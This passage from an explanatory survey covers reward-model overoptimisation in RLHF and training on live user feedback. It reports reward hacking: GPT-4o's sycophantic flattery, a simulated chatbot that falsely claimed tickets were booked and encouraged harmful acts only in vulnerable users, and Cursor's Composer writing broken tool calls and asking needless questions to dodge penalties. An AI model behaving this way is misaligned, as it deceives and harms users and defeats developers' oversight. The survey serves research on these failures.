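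Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea with four rounds of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better answer in each pair. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on these choices, then used RL to optimise a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They varied what carried over from one round to the next, and ran most versions eight times with different random seeds.

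| What carried over | Options | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The newest only; all of them; a sample from every round, no larger than one round's data | All of them |
| Reward models | The newest only; the average of all their scores; the lowest of their scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small proxies |
| Starting policy | The original policy; the previous round's finished policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and finished policies | The original policy |

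Retraining helped a great deal. After the first round, policies past a KL divergence of about 200 collapsed to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, every method of combining comparisons kept gold scores positive at these distances, as long as training restarted from the original policy.

Keeping every comparison gave the highest scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Part of the improvement came from the content of the new labels rather than their number. A proxy trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first-round proxy, yet it prevented the collapse. Keeping the old labels may add less benefit for developers who have many more of them. Wolf's team used 1,000 comparisons a round, which is near the amount at which Gao had found that reward models barely beat chance and at which additional data is especially valuable.

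When the proxies were small, combining old reward models was a poor substitute for keeping the data. With proxies of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest one came close to the best method by the fourth round.

For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round. Each round corrected some of the proxy's errors, which left fewer for the next round to correct. Some overoptimisation remained in every version. The team also compared the full distribution of the proxy's scores with the gold model's, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy's answers became very different from those in the latest data.

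### Why early overoptimisation is hard to undo

The starting policy made the clearest difference between success and failure. When each round continued from the previous round's final policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When each round restarted from the original policy, with comparisons sampled in the same way, scores improved every round.

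Wolf and colleagues blame the loss of variety that comes with long optimisation. RL can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. If almost all of a policy's answers are bad in the same way, even an accurate reward model has few better ones to reward. Starting from a blend of earlier policies improved scores on average, but the most badly overoptimised runs still did not recover.

Restarting avoids this problem, but it discards the previous round's RL training and limits how far the policy can eventually improve. Anthropic's weekly project in 2022 also trained a new policy each time, and these results support that choice.

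The rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. Ideally, they would reach a reward model that stays the same when retrained on the outputs of the policy it produces. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a point if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. RL does not generally meet this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different answer the best one.

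### Updating the reward model at every step

Retraining a whole reward model at every training step would take too many resources. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, which takes fewer resources and needs no new human labels. An ordinary reward model takes only the text of an answer as input. R2M also gives it the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing that text. These numbers change as the policy changes, even if the text stays the same.

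At each step in the chat experiments, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and RL updates the policy. R2M then takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a new preference pair and trains the reward model to widen the gap between their scores. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores of all eight, because they tend to bunch together late in training. R2M updates only the final scoring layer and the small module that reads the hidden states, which keeps the added compute low.

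Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary RL and with R2M, then tested both versions on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge. The win rate was 30.2% with ordinary RL and 38.2% with R2M, or 28.4% and 34.5% after adjusting for answer length. On summaries of Reddit posts, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. In the Llama experiment, the reward model's accuracy on a public set of preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

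The hidden states seem to matter. Replacing them with random noise lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 26.4%, and updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, gave 31.8%.

It is less clear whether R2M corrects a reward model that is wrong about which answers are good, because its new preference pairs come from the reward model's own scores. In one case the paper describes, a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy apologised so persistently that training collapsed. If R2M started with that reward model, many of its new pairs would probably mark an answer containing an apology as the better one.

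Huang and colleagues found that the hidden states of exploitative answers differ from those of normal ones, with an average similarity of 0.45 between the two groups, against 0.67 and 0.75 within them. The reward model could use this difference to separate the groups, but identifying which group people prefer would still require outside information. Unlike Gao and Wolf, the team did not plot a reference reward against the policy's distance from its starting point. R2M's policies moved further from that point and still performed better, which would fit a later peak in the reference reward, but the experiments don't show where the peak is.

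### The gold model's own mistakes

In Gao's and Wolf's experiments, the gold model is never wrong, because the researchers define quality as whatever it scores highly. This is artificial, as the riddle shows. When the small proxy chose from 30,000 answers, it picked one describing a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. The experiment therefore counts the pothole answer as an improvement, though most people would call that ranking a mistake.

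Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their laws describe the gap between a proxy and the judge whose labels trained it, but not any gap between the judge's labels and what people want. They also note that reward models may be too similar to one another for the difference between two of them to stand in for the difference between a reward model and a person. They expected their GPT-3 policies to be too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so they warned that the laws might not hold for more capable models.

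Retraining helped in Wolf's experiments because every new label was correct by definition, which is not true of human labels. The robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object would have earned a high score from both the proxy and the people watching it, so comparing the two scores would have shown no overoptimisation.

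## Scarce expert feedback: training on short stories and research plans

The labels in Wolf's experiments were correct, and they were also plentiful because a gold model can judge an answer almost instantly. A person has to read a short story or a plan for an experiment closely to judge it, which may take most of an hour. They could judge any one output well, but not the tens of thousands that a training run produces.

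### Oversight as a matter of cost

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this is the main use for scalable oversight. Shlegeris expects the more important case to be an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which people could understand given enough time. Discussions of the subject usually imagine an AI whose actions are too subtle for people to understand. A reviewer could work out whether an AI's change to a program adds a security hole, for example, but nobody would have time to review every change.

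Developers therefore have to decide how much to spend on checking each action, and that budget limits how subtle a fault they can catch. Shlegeris accepts that some actions might cost more to check than the whole project is worth, making it impossible in practice to check them, but considers this implausible for early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people.

If larger models learn from fewer examples, it may be best to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each. Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this trade-off on yes-or-no classification tasks in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They priced an accurate label at $1 and a label from a small, less reliable model at 10 cents, then trained a larger model on different mixtures. With a budget of $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels. With $256 or $512, a mixture worked best, and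 from $1,024 upwards the cheap labels were no longer worth buying. Larger models also seemed to need fewer accurate labels, though Mallen and Belrose call their evidence for this weak.

Their labels covered a fixed set of questions. In RL, the policy's outputs change during training, so a developer also has to decide when to buy more labels.

### Training in rounds with an expensive judge

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied how few expert judgments such a run needs. An expert writes a critique of some of the policy's outputs and scores each from 0 to 100. A cheaper language model, the proxy, learns from these critiques and scores, and it scores the outputs during RL. When the expert's scores start to fall, training stops. The expert grades a new batch, the researchers update the proxy, and training resumes.

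They tried this on two tasks, with a stronger language model playing the expert in each:

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model | Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Write a story of about 1,000 words on a given topic | Plan the best first experiment for an AI alignment proposal, to take about a week |

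The story policy wrote 64 stories per training step, or 32,000 in a round of 500 steps. In the fine-tuning schedule that needed the least expert grading, the expert graded 3,000 stories at the start and 1,500 more for each later round, about one for every 21 the policy wrote.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gave human experts 45 minutes to compare two research plans. If grading one plan took them as long, the smallest initial batch in Ye and Benton's research task, 3,000 plans, would take 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Grading everything the policy wrote in the first 250 steps would take 24,000 hours.

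### New instructions or new weights

Ye and Benton measured success by the performance gap recovered, a statistic that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak baseline) / (best attainable result − weak baseline)

Burns's team trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. Their baseline was the weak model's own performance, and their upper limit was the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. For Ye and Benton, the upper limit is the performance reached by using the expert's scores throughout training. If the baseline scored 40 and full expert supervision reached 60, a method that reached 47 would recover 35% of the gap.

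They compared two ways of updating the proxy. The first changes only its prompt. Either a language model reads examples graded by both the expert and the proxy, works out where the two gradings differ, and writes new scoring instructions, or some of the expert's gradings are added to the prompt as examples. The second fine-tunes the proxy's weights to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.

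| Update | Task | Gap recovered | Reduction in expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Stories | Up to 35% | Up to 50-fold |
| New prompt | Research plans | Up to 35% | 30-fold |
| Fine-tuning | Stories | 80% | Up to 20-fold |
| Fine-tuning | Stories | 100% | 3-fold |
| Fine-tuning | Research plans | 100% | 10-fold |

The 35% for research plans is a best case. New prompts generally did no better on that task than the original grading prompt, which was a much stronger baseline than in the story task. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from extra grading instructions.

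Fine-tuning needs a large first batch. With too few examples, it reduced the story proxy's agreement with the expert, and reversing this took somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 samples. The schedules that used less expert feedback also became unstable in later rounds, which may explain why they got no higher than 80%. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied considerably between random seeds even with identical data. The difference between 35% and 80% is probably real, but small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

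To see whether the later rounds mattered, they used each round's story proxy to train a new policy from scratch. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the starting policy's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the starting policy's, but the later proxies agreed better on stories written after several hundred training steps. The later proxies had learned from more stories as well as newer ones, so the test doesn't separate the effects of quantity and newness. In Wolf's experiments, new labels helped even when the total number of labels stayed the same.

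The case for later rounds is weaker for research plans, where overoptimisation was more sudden and further updates often did little to improve the proxy's agreement with the expert. Much of the benefit may have come from the first batch.

Ye and Benton successfully started each round of training from the previous round's policy, but Wolf's policies failed when trained this way. A likely reason is that Ye and Benton tried to stop each round when overoptimisation began, before the policy had lost the ability to write anything good.

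### Critiques and scores

In another version of the story experiment, the proxy learned only the expert's scores. It received as much data as in the schedule with the most expert feedback, but the policy still overoptimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but it then collapsed again. The proxies trained on full gradings were much more resistant to overoptimisation.

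A critique gives the proxy the reason a story is weak, which a score alone does not, since a 55 could reflect a confused plot or a string of clichés. The score-only proxy also produced its number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning before scoring. Some of their advantage may come from this reasoning rather than from the information in the critiques.

Training the proxy did not require the expert's scores. In one test, Ye and Benton showed the proxy the expert's critique but not the score, and had it write its own grading guided by the critique. They then fine-tuned the proxy on these gradings, leaving out any that mentioned the critique, so that it would learn to grade the same way without one. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the same amount of the expert's full gradings. This method would suit human experts, who often find it easier to explain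 what is wrong with a piece of work than to choose between a score of 61 and 64.

Ye and Benton also tried using disagreement to choose which outputs the expert should grade, but it did not help. A similar method had helped Asghari and colleagues, who got only one preference from each pair of answers. A critique of a 1,000-word story is informative whichever story the expert reads, so there may be less to gain from choosing carefully. Mallen and Belrose tried a similar method, buying accurate labels for the examples the model was least sure about. It raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of about $257 but made no difference at the other budgets they tested.

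### Predicting whether training will help

Before spending money on RL, a developer wants to know whether a proxy is good enough. Ye and Benton derived a simple test for this from the way RL uses scores.

An output's advantage is its score minus the average score of the outputs written for the same prompt. RL makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four stories on a topic:

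| Story | Proxy score | Proxy advantage | Expert score | Expert advantage | Product of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | +15 | 60 | +5 | 75 |
| B | 70 | +5 | 70 | +15 | 75 |
| C | 60 | −5 | 50 | −5 | 25 |
| D | 50 | −15 | 40 | −15 | 225 |

The expert's average score is 55. Suppose a training step changes each story's probability by 1% of its current value for every point of proxy advantage. Story A's probability rises from 25% to 28.75% and B's to 26.25%, while C's falls to 23.75% and D's to 21.25%. The expert's average score rises to 56. Training on the proxy helps even though it ranks A above B and the expert does the reverse, because both give D a low score.

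The one-point gain is 1% of the average product of the advantages, which is 100. This holds generally:

change in expert reward ≈ step size × average of (proxy advantage × expert advantage)

The average product equals the correlation between the two sets of advantages (0.8 here) multiplied by the spread of each. The spreads are always positive, so a small step should raise the expert's score if the correlation is positive and lower it if the correlation is negative.

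RL compares only stories written for the same prompt, so correlating the raw scores across all prompts could be misleading. If both graders happened to like stories about the sea, their scores would be correlated even if they disagreed about which sea story was best.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves an exact version of this relationship for a different training method, where a policy imitates its own successful attempts. Judging success by a proxy multiplies the improvement by the correlation between proxy and true advantages, and by a factor that depends on how strongly the policy's choices affect proxy success and true success. If that factor is one and the correlation is 0.5, training on the proxy gives half the improvement that training on true success would.

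In Ye and Benton's experiments, the correlation was a useful guide to which of several similar proxies would work better. It fell during training, and tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to overoptimise against. But it didn't reliably forecast changes in the expert's scores, which fell in some later rounds even though the correlation was positive. When Ye and Benton added up the predicted changes over a whole run, the total was too high, and most steps had a predicted gain even while the expert's scores were falling.

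One reason is that the calculation treats each story's probability as separately adjustable. In a real model, all outputs depend on the same weights, so making one story likelier changes the probabilities of many others. This can't be the whole explanation, because a second version of the forecast, based on the actual changes to the weights, also failed. Around step 560 of one run, it predicted a small drop in the expert's score, but the real drop was much larger.

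Ye and Benton suspect that the problem comes from sudden collapses, when the policy starts to write incoherent, invented or overlong text. While the policy rarely writes incoherent stories, the proxy and the expert have few chances to disagree about them, so the correlation can stay high until such stories become common.

Similar failures occur outside language models. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that agents exploited faulty rewards even when the proxy and true rewards were significantly and positively correlated. The correlation fell during training but was still high for the trained agents.

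The test also uses expert time. Ye and Benton needed roughly 1,000 samples to measure the correlation clearly, not far short of the 1,500 collected for each later round by the schedules that used the least expert feedback. A developer could reuse these gradings to update the proxy, but would have to collect them before knowing whether an update was needed.

### From model experts to human ones

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 supplied both the feedback and the final scores, so these results share the weakness of the earlier experiments with simulated judges. Both models were also stronger than the policies they judged, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the policy. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole procedure with human experts, but other researchers have tested parts of it.

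Critiques written by people help train a reward model. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with reward models that write a critique before choosing the better of two answers. Such models often choose correctly for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The team gave a reward model extra reward when its critique made the same main points as a human one. AI judges preferred the answers of a policy trained with this reward model 52% of the time, against 39% for a policy whose reward model had learned from preference labels alone.

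Most of their data had no human critiques, so they trained another model to predict how closely a critique would match a human one. This model stayed accurate when they kept updating it during training, but a fixed version gradually got worse. The human critiques were all written before training, so the experiment didn't test whether people's comments on the latest outputs would have helped. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, also had a limited supply of human critiques. They combined 12,000 comparisons that had human critiques with 48,000 that had only a preference label, and the resulting reward models beat those from competing training methods on seven benchmarks.

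Goel's team trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to write research plans, then had human experts check the result. During training, a frozen copy of the model graded its plans against checklists extracted from published papers. After about 120 steps, the frozen copy's scores kept rising but those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer kept pace, so the team used the version from step 100. Twenty-five machine-learning experts preferred its plans to the starting model's 70% of the time.

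However, the experts preferred the trained model's plans only 36% of the time on feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary complexity. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings had shown the same problem during training, when its scores for cost and effort got worse while the frozen copy's improved. A stronger model can therefore give useful warning of some faults that people would object to. Stronger models were much less reliable on individual plans, where a panel of three leading models had an agreement of 0.297 with the experts (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

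Newer models' scores come closer to those of human experts. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. However, those ideas did not come from a policy trained to score well with GPT-6 Astra. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the proxies' agreement with the expert declined during that kind of training.

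## Training on live user reactions: GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer

Expert judgments are scarce, but a popular product can collect its users' reactions constantly at almost no cost. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, keep or delete what the model wrote, and continue the conversation or leave. They are reacting to the version they are using, so a developer who trains on these reactions soon after collecting them mostly avoids out-of-date judgments. However, users sometimes like answers that are bad for them, and they often react before they know how an answer turned out. OpenAI and Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, have both published accounts of training on such reactions and of what went wrong.

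### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, GPT-4o was a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

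Late on Sunday 27 April, to reduce the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

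Suppose, for example, that a user asks about a poor business plan, and the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one. Two changes to training each favour the flattering answer by 0.12 points. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.08, so testing them separately reveals no problem. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04 even though the primary signal still scores the candid one higher, and RL starts to make flattery more likely.

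OpenAI's tentative explanation is that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results were generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause with the model's help, not for harm to ordinary users asking for advice.

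OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. In these tests, the company usually measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so a good result on that measure mainly confirmed that the training had worked, and couldn't show whether users were approving of the wrong things. The Gemma experiment had a similar weakness because it was graded by its own simulated chooser.

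The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Despite these impressions, OpenAI went with the positive numbers and launched the update because the test users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

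OpenAI then changed its release process. It said problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (stating invented facts) could now block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It added sycophancy tests, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some releases. It also said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help more with answers users come to regret than with flattery they continue to enjoy.

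### Turning up the weight on user reactions

Meta published a more controlled test of the same kind of reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the Meta AI chatbot, with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on a third reward. This third reward came from a model that predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji. The team then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

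| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences.

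The model learned to say goodbye because people often add a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. With the highest weight on hearts, the model started ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

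The heart predictor had looked very reliable before training. Across ten earlier models, none of them trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. It also predicted the direction of change correctly during training. Predicted and actual hearts rose together, unlike the proxy and reference rewards in Gao's experiments, but the answers became less helpful, so a better predictor would not have solved the problem. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they did not test this.

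### Vulnerable users in a simulation

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed that such a reward could have much worse effects. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the current model talked to these users, and the team updated it with a relative of DPO that learns from single outputs marked good or bad instead of pairs. The feedback stayed current because each round collected new ratings of the latest model.

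The researchers chose situations in which users might reward bad behaviour. In one, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim it had booked the ticket. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training.

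The team then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way, while the others rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from what they wrote about themselves and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. This earned the most reward, because the other 98% still received advice they approved of. Paid evaluators are harder to target individually, since a model usually has no information about who will judge a given answer.

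An A/B test would be unlikely to detect this behaviour, because the 98% of users who aren't vulnerable would notice no change and the vulnerable 2% would give better ratings than before. On published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests could also miss the behaviour unless they include the kinds of conversation in which it appears.

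Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's benchmark scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each update often helped. It stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

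Williams and colleagues simulated all the users in their experiments and wrote the instructions that made them reward bad advice. Their results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common such users are.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

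expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. Users therefore accepted about the same number of suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, a larger model that edits code, reads files and runs commands. Each cycle begins with a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, that people are already using. The editor logs how they respond to it, over billions of tokens of interaction. Cursor's servers convert these logs into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then runs tests on the new checkpoint,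 including its own benchmark of engineering tasks. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users and the cycle starts again.

The process takes about five hours, so more than 30 cycles would fit into one weekly round of Anthropic's 2022 project. Jackson and colleagues say they work this quickly because learning from an older checkpoint's outputs is harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

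Meta's experience supports the general point, though on a scale of months. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch but only 57.5% in December's. Adding the later batches to its training data raised accuracy on December's choices to 74.2%. In a separate A/B test, engagement depth was 10.6% higher with a policy trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations than with one trained on prompts from earlier models'.

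Real users make training less efficient in other ways. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. A user's request gets only one attempt, so it's hard to tell whether a good reaction reflects good work or an easy task. Cursor therefore needs large batches to average out the noise. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from spring 2026, Cursor's Federico Cassano adds that processors sit idle for long periods waiting for fresh data. The model also has to be good before live training starts, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give feedback.

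Cursor reported that, in A/B testing for Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also probably close to the training reward, the same weakness that OpenAI's A/B test had. But a kept edit is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps bad code has to work with it.

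### Composer's two failures

Both failures that Cursor describes came from how it turned behaviour into reward. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by writing a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task.

Training could encourage broken calls even though Cursor had removed them from the data. The likely reason is that, as in DPO, probability taken from discouraged outputs can move to ones that nobody has judged. Because the broken calls were missing from the data, they could gain probability this way but never lose it. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. The post doesn't explain how the team discovered the problem.

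In the second failure, Composer learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, just as silence is often right for Tab. But Tab's simple reward stops favouring silence once the chance of acceptance passes 25%, whereas a quirk in Composer's reward, which Cursor does not describe, meant the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stop the decline.

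### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between the user's behaviour and the final reward may contain a fault. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating just raises the model's score, whereas real users want to get something done and will object, which helps reveal the fault the model exploited.

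Version 12 of Meta's character model fits this argument. The reward model trained on user conversations rated its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but a second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, did so only 43.7% of the time. When real users tried version 12, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the first reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. In a simulation with only the first reward model, version 12 would have looked like the best version yet.

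Composer's failures fit this pattern less well. People whose tasks ended in broken tool calls were presumably annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their annoyance never affected the reward. Complaints didn't correct Composer's habit of asking too many questions either. Cursor's staff had to notice that the editing rate was falling and then work out why.

Cursor's argument also depends on users noticing the harm in time. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough to discover that a program crashes or a button doesn't work, but a security hole may stay hidden for months. Until someone finds it, the edit that introduced it counts as one that stayed in the code, and live training would reward Composer for it just as it does for a good edit.

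Users may also notice what the model is doing and like it, as with GPT-4o. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model". This is true, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data did capture something users wanted, and it still rewarded flattery. Updating more often wouldn't have helped. With a five-hour cycle, OpenAI could have made about nine more updates between finishing the release on Friday and recognising the problem on Sunday. The formal case for constant retraining also depends on the evaluators being right.

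*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes complaints from some users that GPT-4o had become obsequious. Those complaints helped because people at OpenAI read them and decided that they mattered more than the favourable ratings. An automatic system that learned only from the ratings would have kept reinforcing the flattery.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) similarly argues that, for a video recommender, user feedback reduces reward hacking because it directly reflects what people prefer. In its A/B test, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. This result doesn't show whether people were glad to have watched more.

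### Slower feedback and longer tasks

Cursor continued its live training after releasing Composer 2. In the spring 2026 podcast, Cassano said the company was still updating the model every few hours and trying to shorten the cycle. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source training framework, explains how others can build a similar system for code completion. The system trains a model on accepted and rejected suggestions, then runs an A/B test to check whether the new model's acceptance rate is higher.

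Cursor also uses feedback less directly. In a talk, AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson described how the company sorts users' ratings and comments by the weaknesses they reveal, then uses them to design tests and training tasks for later models. Some of these models, such as Composer 2.5, also learn from written feedback on single steps. One kind of test checks whether the model asks for clarification when it should and trusts a user who has already confirmed a decision, a balance that Composer's reward had got wrong. This process is slower, but it lets Cursor consider what a complaint means before training on it.

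Meta has been similarly cautious about using raw reactions. Nie and colleagues found them noisy even after heavy filtering, so they relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. In the end they used only two predictions of user behaviour: whether someone would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used these only to select examples for the model to imitate.

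Cursor expects its live cycle to get longer as Composer takes on bigger tasks. An agent that works in the background for several hours gets a reaction only when the user comes back. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user can judge the finished result instead of a single edit. But that result will contain far more code than one edit, and a user who checks only that the program runs may approve faults in parts they never read.

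## When constant retraining would be enough, and what happens when evaluators are wrong

Cursor retrains Composer every five hours partly so that it doesn't learn from outdated behaviour. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with Atari games, argued that if no small group of decisions matters much, a system that keeps training on its latest decisions will adapt to any change in circumstances before it does serious harm. Developers would still have to find a good objective, meaning a score that rewards the right decisions, but they would not have to anticipate every situation the system might meet.

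Suppose a model sorts a company's email, and customers start writing about a new product. The model may misfile these messages for a day or two, but it improves once it has trained on them, and the company loses very little. The argument for constant retraining would not cover a model that could delete the company's records or interfere with its own training during those two days, because later training couldn't undo the damage.

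A situation can be dangerous even when the stakes of each decision are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand the steps and so couldn't tell which ones to discourage.

### The bound on total loss

Christiano's goal is a limit on how much worse the system does than an aligned model, one that is about as capable and makes the decisions people would want:

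total loss ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T

T is the number of decisions, and ρ is the largest loss any one of them can cause. The delay before retraining, k, is also counted in decisions. For Composer, k would be the number of decisions the model makes in about five hours.

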